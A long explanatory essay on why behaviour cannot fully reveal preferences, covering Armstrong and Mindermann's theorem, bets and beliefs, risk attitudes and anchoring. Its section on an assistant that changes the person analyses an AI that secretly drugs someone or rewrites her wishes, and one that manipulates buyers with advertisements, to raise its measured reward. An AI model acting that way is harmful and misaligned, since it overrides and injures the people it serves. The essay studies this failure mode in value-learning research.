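The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between the best total a policy can earn, M, and the worst, m. If the assistant's policy earns v, its regret is M − v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the assistant earns −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that amount. By Theorem 1, the person's behaviour can't rule out either R or −R.

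Suppose an assistant serves Omar either tea or coffee once a day for ten days without knowing which he wants, and he loses 1 each time he gets the wrong drink. If it always serves tea, its regret could be 10, because he may want coffee. If it alternates, its regret is 5 whichever drink he wants, and no other plan guarantees less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar case with two states, where the safest policy is to alternate between them and lose half the attainable value.

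This bound concerns the worst case. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure Omar wants tea should serve tea, and can expect to lose very little by doing so. Everitt and colleagues themselves call their theorem unsurprising, since a sensor that can fail in any way has no connection with the true reward. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the 2018 NeurIPS conference thought that applying the theorem to human preferences took little work, and advised them to emphasise their finding about simple explanations more.

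### The three-button agent

Armstrong also illustrates the problem with a much simpler agent, H, whose workings we know completely. H presses button B(0) until someone else presses button X, then switches to B(1). Each further press of X makes H switch between the two buttons again. After many turns, H shuts down.

Armstrong lists three things that H might want. If H wants to press B(0), pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. If H wants to press B(1), pressing X is like releasing it from tiresome social obligations. If H is fully rational and wants to press whichever button it is pressing, X changes what gives it pleasure. Pressing X therefore harms H in the first case, helps it in the second and simply changes its tastes in the third, but H's program is the same in all three.

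Some readers objected that H is too simple to want anything. One thought a thermostat was more like a human than H is, and another asked what values a retractable pen might have. Armstrong replied that H was an example and not a proof, and that many of the values people haven't examined closely are much like H, changing in response to things that may or may not matter. He also gave the example of a chess program that avoids losing its bishops. Its goal might be to keep them, or its goal might be to win, with a programming error that makes it overvalue bishops.

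Another reader suggested using biology to choose between the stories. If pressing X lowers H's evolutionary fitness, the reader argued, it damages H, and B(0) is what H really wants. This works only if we assume that an agent wants what is good for its fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption about people, whose goals, they say, are certainly not the same as evolution's.

### An assistant that changes the person

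A person's policy includes what she would do if someone drugged her, deceived her or operated on her brain, so an assistant that can do these things can choose which part of her policy she follows. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* describes an AI that can either secretly inject someone with heroin or leave her to enjoy a massive feast. *Rationality and overriding human preferences* gives two accounts of her wishes that fit the same behaviour but disagree about whether the AI should inject her. If the injection changes what she truly wants, so that her drugged behaviour suits her new wishes perfectly, injecting her is worth 1 and leaving her alone is worth ½. If her wishes stay the same and the drug merely takes control of her, injecting her is worth 0 and leaving her alone is still worth ½.

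Nearly everyone would reject the idea that heroin gives her new and genuine wishes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant might inject her even if it thought this very unlikely. They consider an assistant that can leave a person alone or change her so that she perfectly pursues some new reward function. The assistant gives a small probability ε to the hypothesis that she would genuinely want the new thing after the change. Changing her is then worth

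ε × (her total under the new reward) + (1 − ε) × (her total under the old reward)

where both totals come from her changed behaviour. The assistant also gets to pick the new reward, so it can look for one that is easy to satisfy.

Suppose her present goals are difficult, and she can earn at most 10 of a possible 100 points. The assistant could make her want to hum, which she can do all day for the full 100. While humming, she would still earn 6 points towards her old goals. With ε at 5 per cent, changing her is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, which is more than the 10 she can earn now. The assistant therefore makes her want to hum, although it is 95 per cent sure that this leaves her worse off.

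Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a small chance of getting it. Limiting the size of rewards reduces the danger considerably. If ε were 0.1 per cent in the example, the unlikely hypothesis would add only 0.1 points for humming, so the assistant would gain only if the change left her with more than 9.9 of her original 10 points.

If she is biased, the assistant doesn't need an unlikely hypothesis. It may know exactly what she wants and still get more reward, by her own reward function, if it takes over and makes her pursue that reward perfectly. For example, it could perform brain surgery on a shopper who overpays whenever she hears a high number. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination. They define overriding someone as putting her in a situation where her policy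 leads to high regret. This definition has no natural baseline, so an assistant that fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. One could add a strong dislike of brain surgery to her reward function, but by Theorem 1 her behaviour can't establish that she has this dislike.

They also describe a version of the problem without surgery, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they bought the products, and concludes that they like those products.

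### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise. Here, the person's behaviour corresponds to how things are, her reward function to how they ought to be, and the assumption about her planner to the further premise.

The comparison fits the logic of the theorem, since no list of Omar's journeys implies that the bus is good for him. But "Omar hates getting wet" sounds like a fact about Omar, even if it is hard to observe. It implies an "ought" only when someone adds that an assistant should give him what he wants. Theorem 1 shows that his behaviour doesn't establish that he hates getting wet. It leaves open whether something else could, such as the algorithm in his head, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider in an example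 about poker.

### Does it matter if the planners are absurd?

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on a planner that ignores what the person wants. Nobody believes that people work like this, so a critic can accept the theorem and doubt that it matters. A commenter on Armstrong's post made this case. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this was reason enough to discard any account on which he wanted to be stabbed. He argued that we have plenty of natural assumptions like this, so the need for assumptions is no strong argument against inferring rewards from behaviour.

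Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd reward function is easy to reject. But a great many others remain, and he thought that anyone who kept adding assumptions until only the right reward function was left would in effect be writing that function by hand. When the commenter suggested that a few simple constraints might be enough, Armstrong asked to see them spelled out and predicted that they would get trickier as they became more explicit. He said he was looking for a way around his own result, and he didn't want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning.

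Armstrong and Mindermann reply similarly. They grant that a theorem with no assumptions about the planner is unsurprising, and they put more weight on their claim that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They also point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The commenter relied on one such assumption in the sandwich example. Making the sandwich is compatible with wanting to be stabbed and always doing the opposite of what one wants, but he ruled this out because he already knew that people aren't like that.

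That piece of knowledge is reliable, but we can't tell from it how much of an anchored price is a mistake. The ambiguity also arises without absurd planners. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options with limited attention to what each is worth, and who may also lean towards one by default. Suppose someone picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, which is about 1 on the log-odds scale used in such models. She may value A 2 units more than B, have an attention level of ½ and have no default, since ½ × 2 = 1. Or she may value B 2 units more than A, have the same attention level and lean towards A by 2, since 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. With a suitable default, any values for the two options can fit the data. If we assume that nobody has a default, her choices reveal that she prefers A, but not by how much.

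Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues conclude in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) that, in practice, a method has to assume a planner or learn one from people whose rewards are already known. Under some quite mild assumptions, behaviour still reveals a good deal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person learns from experience, so that her average regret shrinks towards zero. Her behaviour then reveals which action she prefers in each state, but in general nothing more about her preferences. This assumption excludes the Omar who picks the worst option every morning for ever, but also any bias that practice doesn't remove. Yet in the experiment with the unpleasant noise, anchors still affected people's prices after nine rounds.

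## The same ambiguity in beliefs, risk and learning

Economists and psychologists face the same ambiguity when they use common models to infer what people believe, how they feel about risk and how they learn from experience.

### Belief or taste

A person who leaves her umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or she may wrongly expect sun. Her wishes are part of the reward function and her beliefs are part of the planner, so an observer can't infer one without knowing about the other. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory for inferring beliefs from bets. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it's sunny, she presumably thinks rain is more likely, but this follows only if she values $100 equally in both kinds of weather.

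*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) sketches a case that is difficult for this theory, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife may rely on his opinion when she decides whether to have it. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out what he really thinks.

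Suppose his choices show that he values a bet that pays x dollars if she lives and y dollars if she dies at

½x + ½y

The obvious conclusion is that he gives her an even chance. But the same choices also fit a more hopeful husband:

¾ × ⅔x + ¼ × 2y = ½x + ½y

This man thinks she has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to him if she died, perhaps because he would have to pay for help with the children. He accepts and refuses exactly the same bets as the first man.

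Any other probability between 0 and 1 works too. If he thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, a dollar must be worth nine times as much to him if she dies. In general, we can multiply the probability of an event by any positive number and divide the value of money in that event by the same number without changing which bets he prefers, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Baccelli concludes that the bets show only that if Mr Smith cares about the money he would get in an outcome, he doesn't consider that outcome impossible.

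Some reactions to his wife's death would show up in Mr Smith's bets. Suppose he gives her an even chance of surviving, but would become so cautious as a widower that x dollars would be worth only √x to him. He can bet that she dies, or that she lives and a spinner with five equal sectors, one of them red, stops on red, which has a 10 per cent chance. For a $100 prize, he prefers the spinner bet, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than ½ × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize, he prefers to bet on her death, because ½ × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Savage's theory requires people to rank events in the same order whatever the prize, so an observer can see that his bets violate it. But if he would be so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he could follow Savage's rules and still put everything on her survival, just like a man who was certain that she would live.

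Savage replied that the example describes the outcomes badly. He treated "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" as different outcomes, so Mr Smith may value them differently without any change in his tastes. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible bets, including one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage's reply also rules out by definition an idea that insurance economists routinely use, that money can be worth more in some circumstances than in others.

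Some theorists avoid the problem by estimating only the product of probability and value. This is enough to predict many of Mr Smith's decisions, but Mrs Smith can't work out from it what he thinks her chances are.

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) develops a theory of such cases. Baccelli describes a remedy of theirs that uses hypothetical choices. The decision theorist asks Mr Smith to imagine that his wife's chance of survival is exactly one half, and to name the sum, paid if his wife died, that he would find as good as $40 paid if she lived. He will name $40 if money is worth the same to him either way, and $13.33 if it is worth three times as much to him as a widower. Once the decision theorist knows how much he values money in each case, she can divide this out of his bets and recover his beliefs.

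The remedy adds a new kind of data. Nobody can set Mrs Smith's chance of survival to one half, so his answer isn't an observed choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. In another paper, *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that choices don't determine the probabilities, and give an economic reason for selecting one set.

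### Mistake or taste

Mr Smith may be right about the operation, but in other cases the observer knows the true odds and has to decide whether someone has misjudged them. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a woman who bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she can choose between two tickets. Ticket 1 pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, and ticket 2 pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Ticket 1 is worth $102.50 on average and ticket 2 $105, but she chooses ticket 1. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake. If she has seen no flips, she takes the better ticket.

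She seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that tails is "due" after a run of heads. If she thinks tails now has a 60 per cent chance, she values ticket 1 at 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 120 = $106 and ticket 2 at 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 90 = $102.

But she could know that the chance is 50 per cent and enjoy betting on a change. Suppose that, after a run of heads, she gets pleasure worth 10 cents for each dollar a ticket pays on tails above what it pays on heads, and equal displeasure for each dollar it pays the other way. Ticket 1 is then worth $102.50 + $3.50 = $106 to her, and ticket 2 is worth $105 − $3 = $102.

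The two explanations agree on every ticket. If a ticket pays h on heads and t on tails, both give it the value

½(h + t) + d(t − h)

where d is 0.1. The second term can come from a belief that is 10 percentage points too high, from a pleasure of 10 cents per dollar, or from 5 points of the one and 5 cents of the other.

The two explanations imply different ways to help her. Kőszegi and Rabin suppose that she could also bet on a new coin, with tickets that pay $1 less on tails in one case and $1 less on heads in the other. Without a run of heads to influence her, she would take the new version of ticket 2, which is worth $104.50. If she can choose which coin to bet on, she will stay with the old one, because she values ticket 1 at $106 under either explanation. Staying costs her $2 on average if she has misjudged the odds, but is worth $1.50 to her if she enjoys the bet.

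Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, think it is silly to explain the bettor's choices as a taste for betting on changes. They assume that how much people like money doesn't depend on how a coin lands, so her bets are evidence of a false belief. Knowing her mistake helps them learn what else she wants. Suppose that after six heads she arranges to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and after six tails she does the opposite. She is assigning blueberries to the outcome she thinks is more likely, so she must like them better. Someone who thought she just enjoyed betting on changes couldn't draw this conclusion.

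They admit that a rational model can reproduce any behaviour and any claim about what makes a person better off. They favour explaining the behaviour as a mistake because this accounts for more situations with fewer odd assumptions. They also point out that economists who assume perfect rationality need extra assumptions too. For example, a man who always shares his money when he can may enjoy giving, or he may give only to avoid guilt and wish he had never had the chance. He shares in both cases, so we can't tell from his choices whether the opportunity made him happier.

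A theory of false belief can make further predictions. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, show that someone who expects random sequences to reverse can come to expect a long streak to continue, because she concludes that something other than chance is causing it. Assuming a taste for betting on changes doesn't yield this prediction, though someone could add a taste for betting on long streaks. Dorst, in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that expecting reversals may nonetheless be reasonable, because people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability would expect them too.

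The same question has more serious consequences for investors. Small investors often lose a large part of their returns to transaction costs by trading too much. They may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate the shares they buy. Köszegi and Rabin suggest offering them side bets on how those shares will perform. If the investors bet that their new shares will beat the others, they have probably overestimated those shares. As in Mr Smith's case, the test isn't perfect, because investors become poorer when the market falls and may value a payment more then.

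Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be unclear which one. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out her plan. One possible test is to ask people who already know what the later experience is like. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed future time. Those who were craving the drug when asked offered significantly more than those who weren't, although both groups faced the same future situation, so their present state had affected their predictions of what they would want.

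### Attitude to risk or misperception

A choice of insurance can also reflect either a mistaken belief or a preference. Suppose a driver has a 10 per cent chance of making a claim next year. She pays $70 to reduce her deductible, the part of a claim she pays herself, by $500. On average, this reduction is worth only $50. She may think she has a 16 per cent chance of making a claim, which would make the reduction worth $80. Or she may know the true chance but give it a weight of 16 per cent in her decision because the thought of an accident troubles her. Economists call this *probability weighting* and often treat it as part of a person's preferences. Correcting her belief would save her $20 a year on average if she has misjudged the risk, but she may be right to pay the $70 if she dreads an accident.

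Barseghyan, Molinari, O'Donoghue and Teitelbaum studied real choices of insurance deductibles and found that people chose as if small risks were considerably larger than they are. This finding alone is consistent with either a bias, where people overestimate the risks, or a preference, where they know the risks but give them extra weight.

One way to separate them uses the fact that, in the most common theory of probability weighting, an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the alternatives. Each chance p, if it is neither 0 nor 1, is first converted into a number such as

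w(p) = 0.85p + 0.075

The weight of an outcome is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). A claim is the driver's worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − w(0.9) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, as required.

A wheel that stops on red 10 per cent of the time, and on blue and green 45 per cent of the time each, could help distinguish probability weighting from a mistaken belief. If she weights probabilities, red's weight is w(0.1) = 0.16 when it pays the most, but w(0.55) − w(0.45) = 0.085 when it pays the middle prize. If she instead believes that red has a 16 per cent chance, she should use 16 per cent whichever prize red pays. Her choice of deductible never provides this test, because an accident is always the worst outcome in her insurance contract.

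According to *A Model of Anchoring and Adjustment for Decision-Making under Risk* (Jaspersen and Ragin, 2022), a recent experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger suggests that rank doesn't matter, while some earlier experiments reached a different conclusion.

Jaspersen and Ragin show that anchoring can also look like an attitude to risk. In their example, a lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of $50 and a 30 per cent chance of $10, so it is worth $38 on average. A woman who is indifferent to risk finds this average hard to calculate. She starts from the simple average of the two prizes, $30, and adjusts upwards because the larger prize is more likely, but stops at $35, five eighths of the way to $38.

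Someone who calculated perfectly but gave the larger prize a weight of 62.5 per cent would also arrive at 0.625 × 50 + 0.375 × 10 = $35. In general, a person who covers a share g of the distance acts as if each probability p were

gp + (1 − g)/n

where n is the number of possible prizes. If every lottery has the same number of prizes, she is observationally equivalent to a person with this kind of probability weighting.

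Changing the number of prizes can distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could describe the same lottery as two separate 35 per cent chances of $50 and a 30 per cent chance of $10. A person who counts three prizes would start from an average of $36.67 and end at $37.50. Under the theory in which rank matters, she would still value the lottery at $35, because her total chance of $50 is the same. Jaspersen and Ragin report that their model can explain why people respond to this kind of splitting.

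Noisy perception can produce similar behaviour without an anchor. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, model a bidder who wants only to maximise her expected wealth but perceives numbers imprecisely. Because she knows her impressions are unreliable, she does well to adjust her estimates towards the typical value. Suppose the usual prize is $40, and her estimates are on average halfway between that and the true prize. For an even chance of $120, she treats the prize as $80 and bids $40, although the lottery is worth $60. For an even chance of $20, she treats the prize as $30 and bids $15, although the lottery is worth $10. She therefore seems to avoid risk when the prize is large and seek it when the prize is small.

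Khaw and colleagues found this pattern when they asked people what they would pay for lotteries. As potential gains grew, people became more cautious, and as potential losses grew, they became more willing to take risks. The effects were strongest when the chance of winning or losing was very low. The experimenters also showed each person the same lotteries several times because their theory, unlike one based only on tastes, predicts a link between the bias in someone's average bid and how much her bids vary. A model with separate noise in the prizes and the probabilities fitted their data much better than one in which people misread only the lottery's overall value.

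Another test is to change how people state their preferences. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) asked 252 people recruited online to value pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer lottery gave a 20 per cent chance of $3 and the riskier one a 2 per cent chance of $30. In another, the safer lottery gave a 20 per cent chance of $27 and the riskier one an 18 per cent chance of $30. Sometimes people were given a fixed chance of winning and named the prize that would make it as attractive as the lottery. At other times the prize was fixed and they named the chance.

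This table shows which lottery in each pair most people valued more highly. In the first two pairs, the riskier lottery had a 2 or 4 per cent chance of paying, and in the last two it had a 16 or 18 per cent chance.

| What people named | First two pairs | Last two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to win with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| Amount to win with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| Chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
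| Chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

The lotteries were the same throughout, so people with stable preferences would have given the same answer in all four rows. Unbiased random errors can't easily explain the result either, because most of the inconsistencies were in the same directions as the averages. Shubatt and Yang explain the pattern by supposing that people are drawn towards prices that are hard to compare with the lottery. But they acknowledge that one could instead drop the assumption that preferences stay the same when the question changes. Other researchers have explained some of these reversals with preferences that depend on a reference point.

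Shubatt and Yang advise against inferring someone's attitude to risk directly from the price she names. The difference between two prices can still be informative if both were equally hard to work out. This advice depends on their account of what makes a comparison hard.

### Biased learning or repetition

In a common laboratory task, a person repeatedly chooses between two symbols, sees whether she wins each time, and gradually learns which symbol wins more often. Psychologists usually model this learning by giving each symbol a value and, after each choice, moving the chosen symbol's value part of the way towards the result. The fraction of that distance it moves is the *learning rate*.

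Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and both symbols start with a value of 0.5. Mia has a confirmation bias, so she learns more from results that support her choice. Her learning rate is 0.4 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. If she chooses symbol A and wins, its value rises to 0.7, 0.2 above B's. If she loses, its value falls to 0.4, 0.1 below B's.

Noor learns equally from wins and losses, at a rate of 0.3, but she tends to repeat her last choice because the symbol she chose gets a bonus of 0.05. If she chooses A and wins, A is ahead by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. If she chooses A and loses, A is behind by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1. She is therefore exactly as likely as Mia to choose A again, whether she wins or loses.

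We can match any biased learner in this way by giving the other person the average of the two learning rates and a bonus equal to a quarter of the difference between those rates. A psychologist who leaves repetition out of the model will therefore conclude that Noor has a confirmation bias.

This ambiguity is less complete than the others, because Mia and Noor start to differ after another choice. If each wins with A and then loses with it, Mia puts A ahead by 0.06 and Noor by only 0.005. The gap is small and people's choices are erratic, so it takes many trials to detect. The gap also depends on how repetition works, since a bonus that builds up gradually over several choices can match Mia's behaviour more closely than one that depends only on the last choice.

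Sugawara and Katahira tested a model that includes both uneven learning and repetition. In simulations, fitting the model correctly identified which process had produced the choices. When they applied it to people, repetition explained the results of their own online experiment better than uneven learning did, but they still found evidence of uneven learning in one of two older data sets. Palminteri later reanalysed a larger collection of experiments and found that allowing for a tendency to repeat choices that builds up gradually made the estimated confirmation bias smaller but did not remove it. People may well do both, and the estimate of each depends on how the psychologist models the other.

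Even if we found that a person tends to repeat her choices, we still wouldn't know what she wants. She may like what is familiar, in which case a bonus for repetition belongs in her reward function, or she may repeat her choices out of habit and wish that she didn't.

### Two hidden terms

In most of these cases, behaviour depends only on the product or sum of two hidden terms. Mr Smith's bets depend on a probability multiplied by the value of money, so one can increase while the other decreases in proportion without changing his bets. The woman with the coin has a false belief and a pleasure that add up to 0.1, and we can infer only the total from her tickets. The shopper's bias and her liking for the anchor had to balance in a similar way.

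To separate the two terms, an observer needs something that changes one but not the other. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) uses this idea to study people who seem to distrust answers from a computer. In its model, an evaluator approves an answer if she expects its quality to at least equal her dislike of its source. Her expectation combines her prior belief about the source with what she sees in the answer.

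Suppose two evaluators estimate the quality of a computer's answer by giving equal weight to their prior belief about computers and to how good the answer looks, on a scale where 0 is just good enough. The first thinks computers typically score −2, but doesn't dislike them. The second thinks they typically score 0, but dislikes them enough to require an estimate of 1. Both approve an answer only if it looks like a 2 or better, since ½ × (−2) + ½ × 2 = 0 and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. If quality becomes easier to judge, so that prior beliefs get a weight of only a quarter, the first evaluator will approve anything that looks better than about 0.7, while the second will require about 1.3.

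When Antoniou ran an experiment of this kind with answers to economics questions, participants did not systematically favour the human answers, so there was no aversion to divide between belief and taste. In principle, a high opinion of computers could have cancelled out a dislike of them, but there was no sign of this in the data. The method also assumes that clearer information changes only what people believe. If the second evaluator started to like computers once she saw how good their answers were, the observer would mistake her change of taste for a change of belief.

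## The case that anchored choices are rational

The shopper who names a price of $35 for chocolates worth $20 to her may not have made a mistake. She may like to stay near the last number she heard. She may find it tiring to work out what the chocolates are worth to her, and stop early. Or she may treat the number as a hint about their quality. Any of these can make $35 her best choice, but they lead to different predictions and advice.

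### A taste for the anchor

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, try to explain behaviour without irrationality. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for a change in prices or incomes whenever behaviour changes. They count time as well as money in the price. For example, a household produces its enjoyment of music from its own time and listening skill, so the price of that enjoyment includes the time it takes. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, as if their taste had changed. Stigler and Becker argue that these listeners have become more skilled, so they get more enjoyment from each hour and the price of enjoyment has fallen.

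They explain heroin use in the opposite way. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user may take more and more while enjoying it less. They conclude that if he foresaw all this and took the drug anyway, stopping him would make him worse off.

Their essay gives little support for adding a liking for random numbers to the shopper's reward. They describe assumptions about differing or unstable tastes as "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down", and complain that tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom". Calling her liking a stable taste for staying near whatever number came last would only restate what she does, whereas the account of music also predicts who will listen more and at what age.

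In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend rational models differently. In the standard approach as they describe it, "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing, and one option is better for a person than another if she would choose it. They argue that economists design their models only to explain choices, so other data, such as brain scans, can't confirm or refute those models. They still accept that psychology can be useful to economists, as the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes. But we can't tell from a list of the shopper's prices which of them are mistakes.

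Gul and Pesendorfer are willing to explain odd behaviour by adding terms to people's preferences. In their work on temptation, someone offered an apple or candy may take the candy, yet would have been better off with only an apple on offer, because she finds it unpleasant to refuse candy in front of her. She ranks an apple with no candy available first, eating the candy second, and eating the apple while the candy tempts her last. She makes no mistake, and by the same reasoning a shopper who likes the anchor but would be better off not hearing it makes no mistake either.

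Gul and Pesendorfer are right that the prices don't reveal a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports them on this, but it also implies that the prices don't reveal a wish to pay $35. If "better" just means "chosen", the rational description is true by definition, and a friend can't use it to decide whether to warn her about the number.

People also sometimes disown their choices. Caltech describes experiments with lotteries in which people learned that their choices had violated a principle. According to one of the researchers, they said the principle was a good one and they wanted to change their choices. Gul and Pesendorfer could count the new choice as another choice, made in a different situation. Their definition would then rank the options one way before the person learned of the violation and the other way afterwards, but she thinks only one of those rankings is right.

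### A cost of thinking

Stigler and Becker's treatment of habit suggests a better explanation of anchoring. Making a decision takes time and information, so a habit can be cheaper than a fresh choice. They consider someone who regularly buys the same product and must decide how often to look for a cheaper supplier. Let C be the cost of a search, p the price she finds, and δ the rate at which that price rises with each purchase until she searches again. Her total costs are lowest if the number of purchases between searches is about

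√(2C ÷ δp)

If a search costs a shopper $10, the price is $20 and it rises by 1 per cent per purchase, she spends least by searching once every √(2 × 10 ÷ 0.2) = 10 purchases. Each purchase then costs her about $21.90, including search costs, compared with $30 if she searched every time. She saves money by searching rarely, though an observer who sees her miss a bargain on her seventh purchase might think she is acting out of habit.

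In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) apply this reasoning to thought. The number of computations needed for exact reasoning grows exponentially with the number of facts, so a person who insisted on it might not reach even one conclusion in her lifetime. The researchers call a person *resource-rational* if she makes the best use of her limited time and mental capacity.

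Their model describes how someone estimates an unknown quantity, such as the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Her knowledge makes some answers more plausible than others. She starts at the anchor and considers a small random change, up or down. If the new value is more plausible, she moves to it. If it is less plausible, she moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value's plausibility to the old one's. For example, she moves to a value half as plausible 50% of the time. Then she considers another change. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated distributions. After enough steps, her answer depends only on her beliefs and no longer on the anchor.

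Each step takes time, however. The best number of steps is the one that minimises

expected error + cost per step × number of steps

On average, each step removes a similar fraction of the remaining error, so later steps reduce the error by less than earlier ones. Eventually another step isn't worth the effort. If she stops there, her answer is still too close to the anchor.

Lieder and colleagues modelled estimates of facts, but we can apply their idea to the shopper if she has to work out what the chocolates are worth to her. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that each step halves the gap between her estimate and $20, and that she minds taking a step as much as being wrong by $10.

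| Steps | Price | Error | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $60.00 | $0 | $60.00 |
| 1 | $50.00 | $30.00 | $10 | $40.00 |
| 2 | $35.00 | $15.00 | $20 | $35.00 |
| 3 | $27.50 | $7.50 | $30 | $37.50 |
| 4 | $23.75 | $3.75 | $40 | $43.75 |

She does best to take two steps and name $35. In the model, people choose a number of steps that works well on average for the problems they usually face. If she always takes two, a quarter of the distance between her valuation and the anchor remains, so she names ¾V + ¼n for every valuation V and anchor n. The biased planner and the taste for the anchor produced the same formula.

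We can also use the burden of thinking to predict how her price will change. If she is in a hurry and each step is twice the burden, she should take only one step and name $50. If errors matter twice as much instead, she should take three steps and name $27.50.

### How well the model fits

Lieder and colleagues simulated ten findings from earlier experiments. One is that people adjust too little from numbers an experimenter gives them. Another is that they adjust too little from numbers they think of themselves, such as the 212°F from which Americans often start when they estimate the boiling point of water on Everest. Four more findings describe when anchors have a greater effect: when people are busy memorising something, feel uncertain or know little about the subject, and when the anchor is more extreme.

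The remaining four concern motivation. Paying people for accuracy and warning them about the bias both reduce anchoring more when they generate the anchor themselves. Payment also reduces anchoring more when people know whether to adjust up or down, and when the anchor is implausible.

The model reproduced the direction of all ten effects, but was less reliable about their size. Here are some of the comparisons:

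| Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap between a low and a high anchor that remains in the estimates | 48% | 53% |
| Distance adjusted from self-generated anchors | 81% | 81% |
| Distance adjusted while memorising eight letters | 72% | 83% |
| Distance adjusted with nothing to memorise | 101% | 102% |
| Extra adjustment from self-generated anchors when accuracy pays | 33% | 13% |
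| Fall in anchoring on given numbers when accuracy pays | 8% | 42% |
| Fall in anchoring when people learn which way to adjust | 19% | 14% |

The close matches in the first two rows are weak evidence, because Lieder and colleagues chose the size of the model's steps and the penalty for each step to fit those same experiments. The stronger evidence is that the model partly predicted which questions would produce the most anchoring. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.62 across 15 questions with given anchors and at 0.61 across 19 questions with self-generated ones.

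For a stricter test, they took the number of steps from questions with self-generated anchors and the step size from a different experiment, then predicted answers to questions with given anchors. The model correctly predicted that payment would make no difference to those answers. People knew little about the quantities in those questions, so they found many values about equally plausible and were almost as likely to step in the wrong direction as in the right one. The psychologists Epley and Gilovich had concluded from the lack of an effect of payment that given numbers must influence people through a separate mechanism, but the model explains both kinds of anchoring with a single mechanism.

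Other simulations matched the data less closely. In one of the original experiments, business students gave the last three digits of their phone numbers, and the experimenter added 400. The students said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after the resulting year, and then estimated the actual year. Higher numbers led to later estimates, as the model predicts, but the model overstated the effect for the highest numbers.

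Lieder and colleagues also report a companion study in which people adjusted more when errors were penalised more heavily and less when time was, for both kinds of anchor. This supports their account of why people stop adjusting early, but it doesn't explain why anyone would start from a phone number. They say it is still an open question whether people choose their starting points rationally.

### The number as evidence

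People may start from a number because numbers are often informative. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) gives the example of asking people whether Elvis was older or younger than 45 when he died, and then how old he was. They tend to give lower answers than people who are first asked about 75, perhaps because people assume the questioner chose the number for a reason. Similarly, someone making an offer for a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door.

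Suppose the shopper's own impression is that the chocolates are worth $20, give or take $10. A shop assistant then mentions 80, which she takes as a rough guide to their quality. If her own impression has a standard deviation of s and the hint one of h, her best estimate gives the hint a weight of

s² ÷ (s² + h²)

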